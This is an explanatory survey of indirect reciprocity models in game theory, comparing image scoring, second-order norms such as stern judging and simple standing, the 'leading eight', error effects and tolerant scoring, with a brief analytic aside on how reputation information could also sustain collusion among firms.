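# How little information indirect reciprocity needs: reputation labels versus full histories, for cooperation and for collusion

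## What is indirect reciprocity, and how much can a record hold?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which people help those who have helped others. A third party returns the good deed, rather than the person who received it. In direct reciprocity, the same two parties meet repeatedly and can repay each other. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes the two by memory, since direct reciprocity relies on what an individual remembers of a partner and indirect reciprocity relies on the collective memory of a group.

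The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity", and in 1987 he interpreted moral systems as systems of indirect reciprocity in which group members constantly assess one another. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, turned the idea into an evolutionary model in which every player has a score. Online markets such as eBay are a present-day example. As Wolitzky (2022) notes in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, buyers and sellers on eBay often trade only once, may live thousands of miles apart, and can expect the courts to step in only when the cheating is egregious. But a seller who cheats one buyer gets a bad rating and may lose many other customers.

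Indirect reciprocity needs some record of past conduct, ranging from a good-or-bad label to a full history of everyone's actions. Smaller records are easier to keep and pass on, so it matters how little information a record can hold and still sustain cooperation.

### The donation game

Theorists usually study the problem with the donation game. Two strangers meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give up c points to give the recipient a larger number, b, or can refuse, which leaves both scores unchanged. If b = 5 and c = 1, a donor who helps loses one point and the recipient gains five, for a net gain of four. But if the two will never meet again and nobody else learns what happened, a donor who cares only about its own score refuses, because helping would lose it a point.

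The waste is easier to see when each player acts once as donor and once as recipient, as in Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*. Two helpers get b − c = 4 each, and two refusers get 0. When a refuser meets a helper, the refuser gets 5 and the helper gets −1. A player therefore gets one point more by refusing, whatever the other does, so two selfish players each get 0 when they could have had 4.

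The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma because a player gives up the same payoff by helping whether the partner helps or refuses. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, call it a knife-edge case. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does, so results from the donation game may not apply to them.

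### Why being known changes the calculation

Suppose now that word gets around. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a short derivation of what this requires. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and they know any given partner's reputation with probability q. Defectors never help. In a population of cooperators, each cooperator earns b − c per two-way encounter. A lone defector pays nothing and collects b only from partners who have not heard of its conduct, so it earns b(1 − q) on average. Cooperators do better when

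b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. If partners know the defector half the time, the defector earns 2.5 and cooperators earn 4. If they know the defector one time in ten, the defector earns 4.5, more than the cooperators. Nowak and Sigmund, who first derived the condition, note that it resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which relatives help one another when their degree of relatedness exceeds c/b, but with acquaintance in place of kinship.

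The condition is necessary for cooperation but not enough to start it. A cooperator among defectors earns −c(1 − q), because it helps the partners it knows nothing about, while the defectors earn 0. A population of either type can therefore resist invasion by a few of the other. With q = 0.5 and the same b and c, cooperators must make up more than a quarter of the population to outearn defectors under Nowak's payoffs.

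Reputations also take time to form. A newcomer who will never help looks no worse than anyone else until its first refusal. In a model with this feature, Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation requires the average number of rounds in a lifetime to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 1.5 rounds when everyone's conduct is known (q = 1), about 2.3 when q is one half, and 9 when q is one quarter.

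The formula has a larger gap. The number q measures how widely an agent's conduct is known, but does not specify what should be said about it. Lee and colleagues object that q > c/b does not identify which rules for judging conduct will promote cooperation.

### Labels and the rules that set them

Most models condense an agent's past into a coarse public label, usually just "good" or "bad". An assessment rule determines how an observed action changes the actor's label. An action rule determines whether a donor helps, based on the labels. Most commonly, the donor helps only recipients labelled "good". Researchers usually call the two rules together a social norm, as Murase and Hilbe (2023) do in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*.

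Assessment rules differ in how much information about an encounter they use. Say Ann refuses to help Bob. A first-order rule uses only her action. Under image scoring, the best-known rule of this type, helping makes an agent good and refusing makes it bad, whoever the recipient was, so Ann is now bad. A second-order rule also uses Bob's label, so Ann's refusal can count as justified if Bob was bad. A third-order rule adds Ann's own label before the encounter. Under Judging, for example, an agent that refuses to help a bad recipient keeps its previous label, whether good or bad.

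There are four possible first-order assessment rules and 16 second-order ones. A third-order rule must give a verdict for each of eight situations (two actions, two labels for the recipient, two for the donor), which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An action rule must choose for each of four pairs of labels, which makes 16. Lee and colleagues multiply 256 by 16 to get 4,096 norms. An exhaustive search of these norms found the "leading eight", which keep cooperation stable when everyone agrees on the labels.

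Public assessment makes the strong assumption that everyone shares one label for each agent. Under private assessment, each observer keeps its own labels, so Carl may label Ann good while Dora labels her bad. Such disagreement differs from the problem modeled in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, where agents sometimes do not know a partner's label.

Nowak and Sigmund simulated a case with both problems. About ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each encounter and updated their own scores for the donor, while everyone else kept their old scores. Strategies willing to help a stranger with a neutral score made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The average player had as many encounters in the large groups as in the small ones, but a smaller share of the group saw each encounter.

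### Errors and stability

Agents can act wrongly, as when a donor who means to help fails to do so, perhaps for lack of resources, or judge wrongly, as when observers mistake what the donor did or attach the wrong label to it. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* gives the probability that observers see a well-meaning donor help as (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂, where e₁ is the rate of failed help and e₂ the rate of misperception. If both rates are 5%, observers see a refusal nearly one time in ten when a donor means to help.

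*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out how much error the incentive to help can withstand by calculating what a good label is worth. Under a second-order norm where donors help the good and refuse the bad, a good label is worth exactly b, the benefit of being helped once. This is because an agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient each round, so on average it is a recipient once before it next acts as donor and earns a new label.

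Now suppose that under the norm, donors should get a good label for helping a good recipient and a bad label for refusing one, but observers assign the wrong label with probability μ. Helping then yields a good label with probability 1 − μ and refusing yields one with probability μ, so the donor gains from helping if (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, this holds for any μ below 0.4. The result depends on public assessment, under which everyone shares the same label even when it is wrong. Cooperation can suffer even while the incentive to help remains. When μ is just below 0.4, almost four in ten agents who have followed the norm carry a bad label, and donors refuse to help them.

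A norm is stable if it holds up against agents who do something else. Biologists call a norm evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone follows it, a few mutants who behave differently earn less and so do not spread. Economists call a pattern of play a strict equilibrium if any agent who departed from it alone would do worse. In a weak equilibrium, a departing agent does equally well, so deviations can accumulate by chance, which is the problem with plain image scoring.

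This test includes errors because, without them, everyone in a cooperative population would be good and no donor would ever meet a bad recipient, so the norm's rule for that meeting would not affect anyone's payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues explain that, in models with public assessment, a lone mutant can change how it acts but not how the population assigns labels. Stability in these models therefore means stability against disobedience, and we can infer little from it about what happens if some agents begin to judge by different standards.

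### From no record to a complete log

In theory, a community can cooperate with no record at all. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation although each agent knows only its own experience. In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, Ahn and Suominen (1999) explain that any player who is cheated starts cheating everyone, so players behave well for fear of setting off a collapse. However, one player who never cooperates can ruin the arrangement for everyone. Wolitzky argues that once a model allows a little uncertainty about such players, a community needs penalties aimed at particular individuals, which require extensive information.

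The smallest record that can distinguish one agent from another is one bit. In a simplified version of Nowak and Sigmund's model, the bit shows whether an agent helped or refused the last time it was a donor. The next larger record is a count. Their main model uses a running score that rises by one for each act of help and falls by one for each refusal, and a donor helps recipients whose score reaches some threshold. Clark and colleagues count only defections and treat an agent as good while the count stays below a limit. A count distinguishes a habitual offender from someone who offended once, but not an old offence from a recent one. Distinguishing old from recent offences requires a list of the agent's own actions in order, which economists call a first-order record.

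A second-order record adds what partners did to the agent in those same encounters. "Order" means something different here than it does for assessment rules. A second-order record can show that Ann defected against someone who defected against her, but not whether that partner had a bad label when they met. Answering such questions for everyone requires a full history, which covers every action, its target and its circumstances.

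After ten encounters, an agent's good-or-bad label still takes one bit. A count of the agent's refusals has 11 possible values, or about 3.5 bits. The ordered list of the agent's own actions has 1,024 possible forms, or 10 bits, and adding the partner's action in each encounter makes it 20. In a community of 100 agents who have each acted as donor ten times, the labels take 100 bits in total, while a log of the donor, recipient and action in each of the 1,000 encounters takes over 14,000, even without the circumstances.

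### What is stored, what is seen, what is read

Figures like these can mislead because they give only the size of the label, which is how much the record stores. It also matters how much an assessor must see to update the record and how much the next partner must read to act. These three quantities can differ widely for the same norm.

| Kind of record | Stored for each agent | Seen by the assessor at each update | Read by the next donor |
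|---|---|---|---|
| Label under image scoring | One bit | The donor's action | The recipient's label |
| Label under a second-order rule | One bit | The action and the recipient's label | The recipient's label |
| Label under a third-order rule | One bit | The action and both labels | The recipient's label, and often the donor's own |
| Count of defections with a limit | A number | The agent's own action | Whether each party is below the limit |
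| Full history | Every action and its setting | Everything, but with no verdict to reach | As much as the donor's rule requires |

Economists and biologists can disagree about how much information the same norm needs. Under norms based on standing, an agent generally keeps its good name if it refuses only those in bad standing. Clark and colleagues object that judging Ann's refusal of Bob requires knowing how Bob treated Carl, how Carl treated his own partners, and so on without end. In Glynatsi and colleagues' framework, a norm of this type needs only one bit per agent. Both descriptions are correct, but one bit is enough only if someone has kept Bob's label up to date and the assessor can trust it. The label then already reflects the chain of earlier judgments. Without such a label, the assessor would have to reconstruct that chain.

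A coarse label can greatly reduce what partners have to read about each other without much reducing what someone has to observe. In the labelling schemes that Kandori and others studied, partners see only each other's labels, but both partners' actions and labels go into the update. Ahn and Suominen point out that in a large population this requires some efficient mechanism for gathering and passing on information, such as a medieval law judge or a credit bureau. Such a body could keep a detailed file on everyone and show the next partner a single bit.

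### Cooperation among competitors

A price-fixing ring is also a group whose members cooperate. A member that keeps its price high gives up the sales it could win by undercutting the others, and the others gain from its restraint. In the donation game's terms, it bears a cost c to give them a benefit b. The customers, who pay the higher price, are not players in the game. Kandori proved that a community whose members carry suitably updated labels can reach any mutually beneficial outcome. "Mutually beneficial" here means beneficial to the players, so a high price can be such an outcome for the firms that charge it.

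Economists have long treated cooperation and collusion as related problems. Wolitzky notes that collusion among a few producers is a typical motivation for the theory of repeated games, which economists now also apply to cooperation in large societies. A cartel's members are usually few and deal with one another repeatedly, while the donation game is about strangers. Still, information that sustains cooperation may also sustain collusion, unless a cartel needs details that a good-or-bad label leaves out, such as who sold how much and at what price.

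## Why does a plain image score fail to keep cooperation stable?

With image scoring, observers need to know only whether the donor helped. In simulations it supported cooperation for long stretches, but defectors eventually spread. Cooperation depends on enough agents refusing to help bad recipients, but a donor who refuses becomes bad too, so agents have no self-interested reason to do it.

### Nowak and Sigmund's simulations

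Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with scores from −5 to +5. Each player started with a score of zero and had a fixed threshold, k. It helped recipients whose score was at least k, so a player with k = −5 helped everyone and a player with k = +6 helped no one. Nowak and Sigmund counted players with k of zero or below as cooperative because they help newcomers.

In each generation, 125 randomly chosen pairs met, so the average player had 2.5 encounters in its life, as donor or recipient. Helping cost the donor 0.1 and gave the recipient 1. Players then left offspring in proportion to the points they earned, and the offspring inherited their parent's threshold. Starting from a random mix, the thresholds −4, −1 and 0 dominated after 20 generations. By generation 166 every player had k = 0. This is the strictest cooperative threshold, because players with it help newcomers but turn away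 anyone who has refused help more often than given it.

That run had no mutation, so a strategy that died out could not come back. When Nowak and Sigmund gave each newborn a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random threshold and raised the number of pairs to 300, the population cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. Discriminators, who help only recipients with a high enough score, first established cooperation. With few low scorers left, players who helped everyone did just as well as discriminators, and their numbers grew by chance. Defectors then exploited them and took over, until discriminators returned. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

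In a smaller model, the outcome depends heavily on the share of discriminators. Labels are good or bad, and each player acts as donor and recipient in each of two rounds. Suppose a few defectors enter a population of discriminators and unconditional helpers, with b = 5 and c = 1. By Nowak and Sigmund's formulas, the defectors die out at once if discriminators make up more than 40% of the population, and take over if they make up less than 25%. Between those figures, the defectors multiply at first, displacing unconditional helpers, but then die out and leave more discriminators than before. Frequent small invasions can therefore protect cooperation by keeping the share of discriminators from drifting too low.

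### Why it does not pay to discriminate

Suppose Ann can help Bob at a cost of c. In the one-bit version of image scoring, she will be good if she helps and bad if she refuses. Let V be the extra amount she can expect to earn with a good label before she next acts as donor. She gains by helping if

V > c.

Bob's label does not appear in this inequality because Ann gives up the same amount by helping him whether he is good or bad, and the effect on her own label is the same. She should help everyone if V is greater than c and no one if V is less than c. If the two are equal, her choice makes no difference. She therefore never strictly gains by helping only the good.

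The argument depends on the donation game's additive payoffs, under which helping lowers the helper's payoff by the same amount whatever the other party does. It can fail in other prisoner's dilemmas.

The value of a good label, V, depends on how many others discriminate. It is b if everyone does and zb if only a share z of the population does. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping everyone is the best policy when more than 20% of the population discriminates. If everyone else discriminates, an agent that refuses to help a bad recipient saves one point and loses five.

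Nowak and Sigmund recognised that discriminators lower their own scores when they refuse to help. They thought people were more likely to use something like standing, which excuses such refusals. But they noted that under standing, an observer who does not know why a donor refused can misjudge the refusal, and that image scoring is less demanding.

A wider range of scores does not solve the problem. A donor with a score of 3 can refuse a bad recipient and keep a good reputation, but it can also refuse a good recipient with the same effect on its score. Nowak and Sigmund's own simulations show this incentive to refuse. When players had full information and could stop helping once their own score reached some level, the most common strategy was to help recipients with a score of at least zero, but only while the player's own score was below 1. Donors helped in 55% of encounters.

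Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, asked why image scoring had spread in earlier simulations if individuals do not benefit from using it. They pointed out that those simulations followed one small group with no migration, where a strategy can spread by chance even if selection does not favour it. In their own simulations of several groups linked by migration, selection eliminated image scoring unless chance effects were very strong or helping reduced the helper's payoff very little.

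### What errors do to the labels

Discriminators gain nothing from discriminating when there are no errors, but they lose by it once errors occur, because they start to meet recipients who have a bad score despite having done nothing wrong.

Suppose everyone discriminates, everyone shares the same labels, and each judgement is wrong with probability m. Let g be the share of agents labelled good. A donor meets a good recipient with probability g and helps, which earns it a good label unless the observer errs. With probability 1 − g it meets a bad recipient and refuses, which earns it a good label only if the observer errs. After each agent has acted once as donor, the share labelled good is

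g′ = (1 − m)g + m(1 − g).

The share stops changing only at one half, for any m strictly between zero and one. Each round multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2m. If m = 0.01 and everyone starts out good, 99% are good after one round and about 75% after 34 rounds. A smaller error rate only delays the decline. With m = 0.001, the share takes about 346 rounds to fall to 75%.

The figure of one half depends on errors in both directions, so that some refusers are labelled good by mistake. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) considers a different error, in which a donor means to help but fails. This error can turn a good agent bad but never the reverse. If help fails with probability e, the equation becomes g′ = (1 − e)g, and eventually everyone is bad.

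| Times each agent has acted as donor | Share labelled good, 1% of judgements wrong | Share labelled good, 1% of intended help fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 50 | 68% | 61% |
| 100 | 57% | 37% |
| 200 | 51% | 13% |

Either way, a donor who meets an agent wrongly labelled bad refuses to help, gets a bad label for refusing, and so gives the next donor a reason to refuse.

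Such a population cannot last because unconditional helpers earn more than discriminators. With b = 5, c = 1 and 1% of judgements wrong, discriminators who have settled at one half give and receive help half the time, and earn 2 points per round. An agent that helps everyone has a good label 99% of the time and earns 3.95, while a defector earns 0.05. Unconditional helpers therefore spread, and a good label becomes less valuable as they do.

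### From unconditional helpers to defectors

Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, added errors to the one-bit model and concluded that image scoring could not support indirect reciprocity. In the error-free model, mixtures of discriminators and unconditional helpers can resist defectors if there are enough discriminators. With errors, unconditional helpers outcompete discriminators until defectors can invade. Panchanathan and Boyd argued that people must be able to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones, which requires knowing more than what others did.

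Sigmund's account of the same process shows that cooperation can stay high for a long time before it fails. Suppose 5% of intended help fails, with b = 5 and c = 1 as before, and agents have many encounters in a lifetime. Discriminators settle at about 21% of the population, and unconditional helpers make up the rest. Donors help in about 94% of encounters, because the many unconditional helpers nearly always have good labels, and discriminators can restore their own labels by helping them.

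At this point, however, defectors earn the same as everyone else. Selection can hold the share of discriminators near 21%, but it doesn't stop defectors from gradually replacing the unconditional helpers by chance. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* describes this as drift along a line of equilibria, from a cooperative end that attracts the population to an end that repels it, after which everyone defects.

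A plain image score can keep cooperation stable under special assumptions. Sigmund notes that if agents learn more people's reputations as they age, a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can repel small groups of defectors. Cooperation can also be stable in some models with a fixed number of rounds, in which everyone moves in step.

A small change to image scoring might be enough to keep cooperation stable. In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) simulated competition among 2,080 norms, with each player keeping its own opinions of the others. The most successful norm was close to image scoring, except that a good agent could refuse to help a bad one without losing its good label. However, cooperation was hard to maintain when everyone mixed freely, and it evolved reliably only in populations divided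 into groups.

### Looking at more than one action

The economist Ulrich Berger proposed a different fix, tolerant scoring, in *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity*, a 2010 talk that became a 2011 paper with the same title. A donor looks at two of the recipient's past actions, chosen at random, and refuses to help only if both were refusals. The donor needs no information about the people the recipient helped or refused.

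Suppose an agent has helped in a share p of its past encounters. The chance that both sampled actions are refusals is (1 − p)², so a tolerant discriminator intends to help with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If 8% of intended help fails, it actually helps with probability 0.92 × [1 − (1 − p)²]. In a population of tolerant discriminators, p settles where it equals this probability, at about 91%, just under the 92% that unconditional helpers would achieve. If donors looked at one action instead of two, they would help with probability 0.92p, and p would fall to zero.

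Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, extended the idea to any number of observations and any level of tolerance. They showed that tolerant discriminators can be evolutionarily stable with two or more observations, because helping more often then has diminishing returns. An agent that helps slightly more often than the others gives up more but receives hardly any extra help, since the others already forgave its occasional refusals. An agent that helps much less often is more likely to be seen refusing twice, and the help it loses is worth more than what it saves by refusing.

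With b = 5, c = 1 and the 8% failure rate, a tolerant discriminator among its own kind earns 3.652 points per round. An agent that refuses after seeing even one refusal earns 3.583, and a defector earns nothing. An unconditional helper earns 3.651, only 0.001 less than the tolerant discriminator, so selection against excessive generosity is very weak.

The costs and error rates also have to match. For two observations, Berger and Grüne's conditions for stability against other levels of tolerance reduce to

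e(2 − e) < c/b < 4e(1 − e),

where e is the probability that intended help fails, which must be below one half. With b = 5 and c = 1, e must lie between about 5.3% and 10.6%. If help fails less often than that, an agent can get away with helping less, because a single refusal is rarely followed by a second one in the sample. If help fails more often, it pays to help everyone and so keep one's record as clean as possible. Errors, which ruin one-bit scoring, are thus necessary for tolerant scoring to be stable.

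Donors who observe more actions can cooperate under a wider range of conditions, sometimes as a stable mixture of two neighbouring tolerance levels. Berger and Grüne's calculations suggest that, with very many observations, some stable cooperative population exists whenever the donor gives up less than half of what the recipient gains. Such a population may still be hard to reach. In Berger's model, agents who occasionally switch to whichever strategy is currently doing best can learn to be tolerant discriminators. But Berger and Grüne find that discriminators cannot overcome a population that already defects, and they did not calculate how many discriminators are needed to start cooperation.

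Tolerant scoring also needs more than a one-bit record. The donor reads only two past actions, but these are drawn at random from an agent's whole past, so someone must keep a list of all the agent's actions, or at least a count of how often the agent helped and refused.

Its stability also has a more basic limit, because Berger and Grüne consider only strategies that always respond the same way to a given sample. An agent's income still depends on how often it helps, not on whom it helps. An agent that ignores reputations and helps at random 91% of the time therefore earns exactly as much as a tolerant discriminator in the example above. Such agents can become more common by chance, as unconditional helpers do under plain image scoring, which lets defectors spread. Berger and Grüne accept this objection, citing a proof by Heller and Mohlin that defection is the only stable outcome when agents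 see only their partners' past actions and may use any strategy.

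## What does it add to know whom an agent refused?

Second-order rules also use the recipient's label, so they can excuse a justified refusal, which image scoring cannot do. Each agent's record is still only one bit.

### How the rules judge a refusal

The best-known second-order rules are simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Like image scoring, all three call a donor good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one. They differ in how they judge a donor who meets a bad recipient, as the comparison by Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, makes clear:

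| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Simple standing is the most lenient of the second-order rules, since a donor gets a bad label only for refusing a good recipient. Stern judging also gives a bad label for helping a bad recipient. Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad label whether it helps or refuses.

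Suppose Ann, Bob, Carl and Dora all start with good reputations and help only others who have one. Bob means to help Carl but has nothing to give. Ann then meets Bob, and after that Dora meets Ann.

| Encounter | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob fails to help Carl | Bob becomes bad | Bob becomes bad | Bob becomes bad | Bob becomes bad |
| Ann refuses Bob | Ann becomes bad | Ann stays good | Ann stays good | Ann becomes bad |
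| Dora meets Ann | Dora refuses and becomes bad | Dora helps and stays good | Dora helps and stays good | Dora refuses and becomes bad |

Under image scoring and shunning, Ann and Dora lose their good labels because of Bob's mishap, although neither did anything wrong. Under simple standing and stern judging, only Bob loses his, and he can recover it by helping the next good recipient he meets.

If Ann had helped Bob instead, she would have stayed good under simple standing, and Dora would have helped her. Stern judging would have made Ann bad, so Dora would have had to refuse her to stay good herself.

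According to *A tale of two defectors*, standing requires information about intent, while image scoring does not. Models with public labels use Bob's label instead. The assessor doesn't know why Ann refused Bob, only that he had a bad label at the time. The label is an imperfect substitute for knowing her intent, because a selfish agent who never helps anyone would also get a good label for refusing Bob. But such an agent rarely meets anyone with a bad label in a cooperative population, and it loses its own good label as soon as it refuses someone with a good label.

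### Why it now pays to refuse the bad

Under image scoring, a donor who refuses a bad recipient loses its good label, which is worth b when everyone else discriminates. The second-order rules remove this penalty. With b = 5 and c = 1 again, Ann saves one point by refusing Bob under simple standing, where she will be good whether or not she helps him, and under shunning, where she will be bad either way. Under stern judging, refusing also earns her a label worth five, so it leaves her six points better off than helping. Under all three rules, she still benefits from helping a good recipient, because she gives up one point and earns a label worth five. Discriminating is therefore the best policy under these rules, which it never was under image scoring.

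### What errors do to the labels

Suppose, as before, that everyone discriminates, everyone shares the same labels, and each judgement is wrong with probability m. Under stern judging, a donor deserves a good label for helping a good recipient and for refusing a bad one. In both cases it gets that label with probability 1 − m. If g is the share of agents labelled good, the share after each agent has acted once as donor is

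g′ = (1 − m)g + (1 − m)(1 − g) = 1 − m.

With an error rate of m = 0.01, 99% of agents have a good label after one round, even if everyone started out bad, and the share stays there. Under image scoring, the same error rate eventually leaves only half of them with a good label.

Under simple standing, the share of good agents is also 1 − m, because simple standing differs from stern judging only in the label it assigns for helping a bad agent, which discriminators never do. Shunning assigns a bad label for refusing to help a bad agent, so its equation is the same as image scoring's and the share falls to one half. Glynatsi and colleagues' general equation for the share gives the same values.

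Failed help also does little harm under stern judging or simple standing. If 1% of intended help fails and judgements are otherwise correct, the share of agents labelled good settles at 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%, whereas under image scoring it falls to zero.

Accurate labels also stop unconditional helpers from spreading. With b = 5, c = 1 and 1% of judgements wrong, discriminators earn 3.96 points per round under either stern judging or simple standing. An unconditional helper among them earns 3.95 under simple standing and 3.90 under stern judging, which labels it bad whenever it helps someone labelled bad. A defector earns about 0.10 under both rules. Selection therefore favours discriminators under both, but selection against unconditional helpers is about six times as strong under stern judging.

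Sasaki and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. They placed 400 agents on a ring-shaped network where each met only its neighbours, with mistaken actions and mistaken judgements each occurring at a rate of 1%. With public labels, stern judging and simple standing led to almost full cooperation when the benefit of help was large. Under shunning, discriminators could take over the whole population and still help each other at most about 60% of the time. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* describes a broad consensus that, with public labels, stern judging promotes the most cooperation of any second-order rule, with simple standing a close second. Disagreement among observers about who is good changes this ranking and can ruin cooperation under stern judging.

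### The leading eight

Simple standing and stern judging are two of many possible rules. The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found the leading eight through an exhaustive search, in papers published in 2004 and 2006. Each of the 4,096 norms combines an assessment rule's eight verdicts with an action rule's four instructions to donors. Some of these norms are equivalent because they differ only in which label is called "good" and which is called "bad".

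A norm passed if it led to almost full cooperation when everyone followed it and errors were rare, and if it was stable, meaning that a few mutants with any of the other 15 action rules would earn less than everyone else. Testing a norm involves calculating the long-run share of good labels, then how often donors help, and then what each type of mutant would earn.

Eight norms passed for a broad range of benefits and costs. Murase and Hilbe summarise what they share in four principles:

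- Cooperation continues among the good: a good donor helps a good recipient and stays good.
- Defectors are identifiable: any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Refusing the bad is excusable: a good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good.
- Apology works: a bad donor helps a good recipient and becomes good again.

These principles settle five of the eight verdicts. The other three can go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and all of them work:

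| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor should do with a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
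| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

The open verdicts matter little because they concern rare events. A good donor who follows the norm never helps a bad recipient, and two bad agents rarely meet. If 1% of the population is bad, two bad agents meet in about one encounter in 10,000.

Image scoring and shunning are missing from the list because they do not excuse a justified refusal. Of the rules on the list, only simple standing and stern judging are second-order. The other six also use the donor's own label.

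The staying norm prescribes no assessment when the recipient is bad, as *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* explains. The donor keeps its old label, so the assessor doesn't need to know whether the donor helped. Glynatsi and colleagues find that staying is stable over a wider range of conditions than any other member of the leading eight.

Murase and Hilbe also identified 16 norms that are stable only if b is more than twice c. Under these norms, a bad donor recovers its good label by refusing to help a good recipient. An agent that always refuses therefore alternates between good and bad labels, and earns b/2 per round without helping anyone. Agents that follow the norm earn b − c, which is larger only if b > 2c. The leading eight avoid this problem by requiring a bad agent to help someone before it can be good again.

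### Why stern judging tends to win

The stability test gives no reason to prefer stern judging to simple standing. Glynatsi and colleagues showed that the two have exactly the same threshold even when errors are common. Let m be the rate of wrong judgements, e the rate of failed help, and d the rate at which observers mistake a refusal for help. Both norms are then stable if

(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − d)b > c.

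If all three rates are 5%, the benefit must be at least about 1.23 times the cost.

Stern judging nevertheless did best when Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) made norms compete in *Stern-Judging*. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 members each. Every tribe had one assessment rule, drawn at first from the 256 third-order rules, and its members could follow any of the 16 action rules. In each generation, every member met every other member of the tribe once. An onlooker judged the donor and told the rest of the tribe the verdict. Members who earned more had more imitators in the next generation.

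Sometimes two tribes came into conflict, and the tribe with the higher average payoff was more likely to win. The loser's assessment rule then moved towards the winner's, with each of the eight verdicts switching separately. Pacheco and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 10,000 generations for each value of b, and recorded which verdicts at least 98% of tribes shared near the end. Together, the verdicts that prevailed in most runs made up stern judging. This happened with every type of conflict they tried, including direct comparisons of wealth and a war of attrition. A tribe's rule could also depend on the donor's own label, but stern judging does not.

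Pacheco and colleagues attribute this success to a lack of ambiguity. Whoever the recipient is, one move is good and the other is bad, and a single good move restores a lost reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest a related reason. They calculated the average payoff of mutants using the 15 alternative action rules and found that mutants lose more by departing from stern judging than from simple standing. Both norms have the same threshold for stability, but a population of stern judges drives out mutants faster.

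These simulations don't show that people would settle on stern judging. Everyone in a tribe used the same rule, and Pacheco and colleagues did not model how individuals acquire it. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that standard models impose one norm on everyone, despite experimental evidence that norms vary between people. Pacheco and colleagues also said that their method, which passes on verdicts one at a time, is artificial.

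The best norm can also depend on the setting. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose cooperation replenishes a shared resource and whose defection depletes it. Lenient norms could do well when the resource was scarce and its level fixed, but only strictly discriminating norms remained viable once behaviour could change that level.

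### Do older reputations help?

The recipient's current label is useful, and its previous label might also help, because an agent who has been bad for some time may deserve different treatment from one who has just become bad. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) tested this in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* with fourth-order norms, which use the donor's action, the donor's label, and the recipient's current and previous labels. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such assessment rules and 2⁸ = 256 action rules.

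Santos and colleagues simulated a population of 50 under each of these assessment rules, with b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 1%. Agents started with random action rules and tended to copy those who earned more. The researchers then measured the share of encounters in which donors helped. They measured each rule's complexity by counting the terms in the shortest logical formula that expresses it. Image scoring has a complexity of 1 ("the donor helped"), and simple standing has a complexity of 2 ("the donor helped or the recipient was bad"). Stern judging has a complexity of 4, because its formula needs two combinations of action and label. The most complex rules reach 32.

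Stern judging led to cooperation in more than 90% of encounters, and none of the more complex rules did noticeably better. Only about 0.2% of the fourth-order rules exceeded 90% cooperation, compared with about 2% of the 256 third-order rules. Adding the previous label could even reduce cooperation, because it gave donors more ways to behave. Simple standing supported high cooperation when donors could use only current labels, but not when they could also use previous ones.

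Santos and colleagues found that the rules that worked share a pattern. A donor becomes good by helping a recipient who is good now and was good before, and becomes bad by refusing such a recipient. A good donor stays good by refusing a recipient who is bad now and was bad before, and becomes bad by helping one. Of the leading eight, the four that label a good donor bad for helping someone bad (L2, L5, L6 and L8) fit this pattern. Stern judging is the simplest rule that fits.

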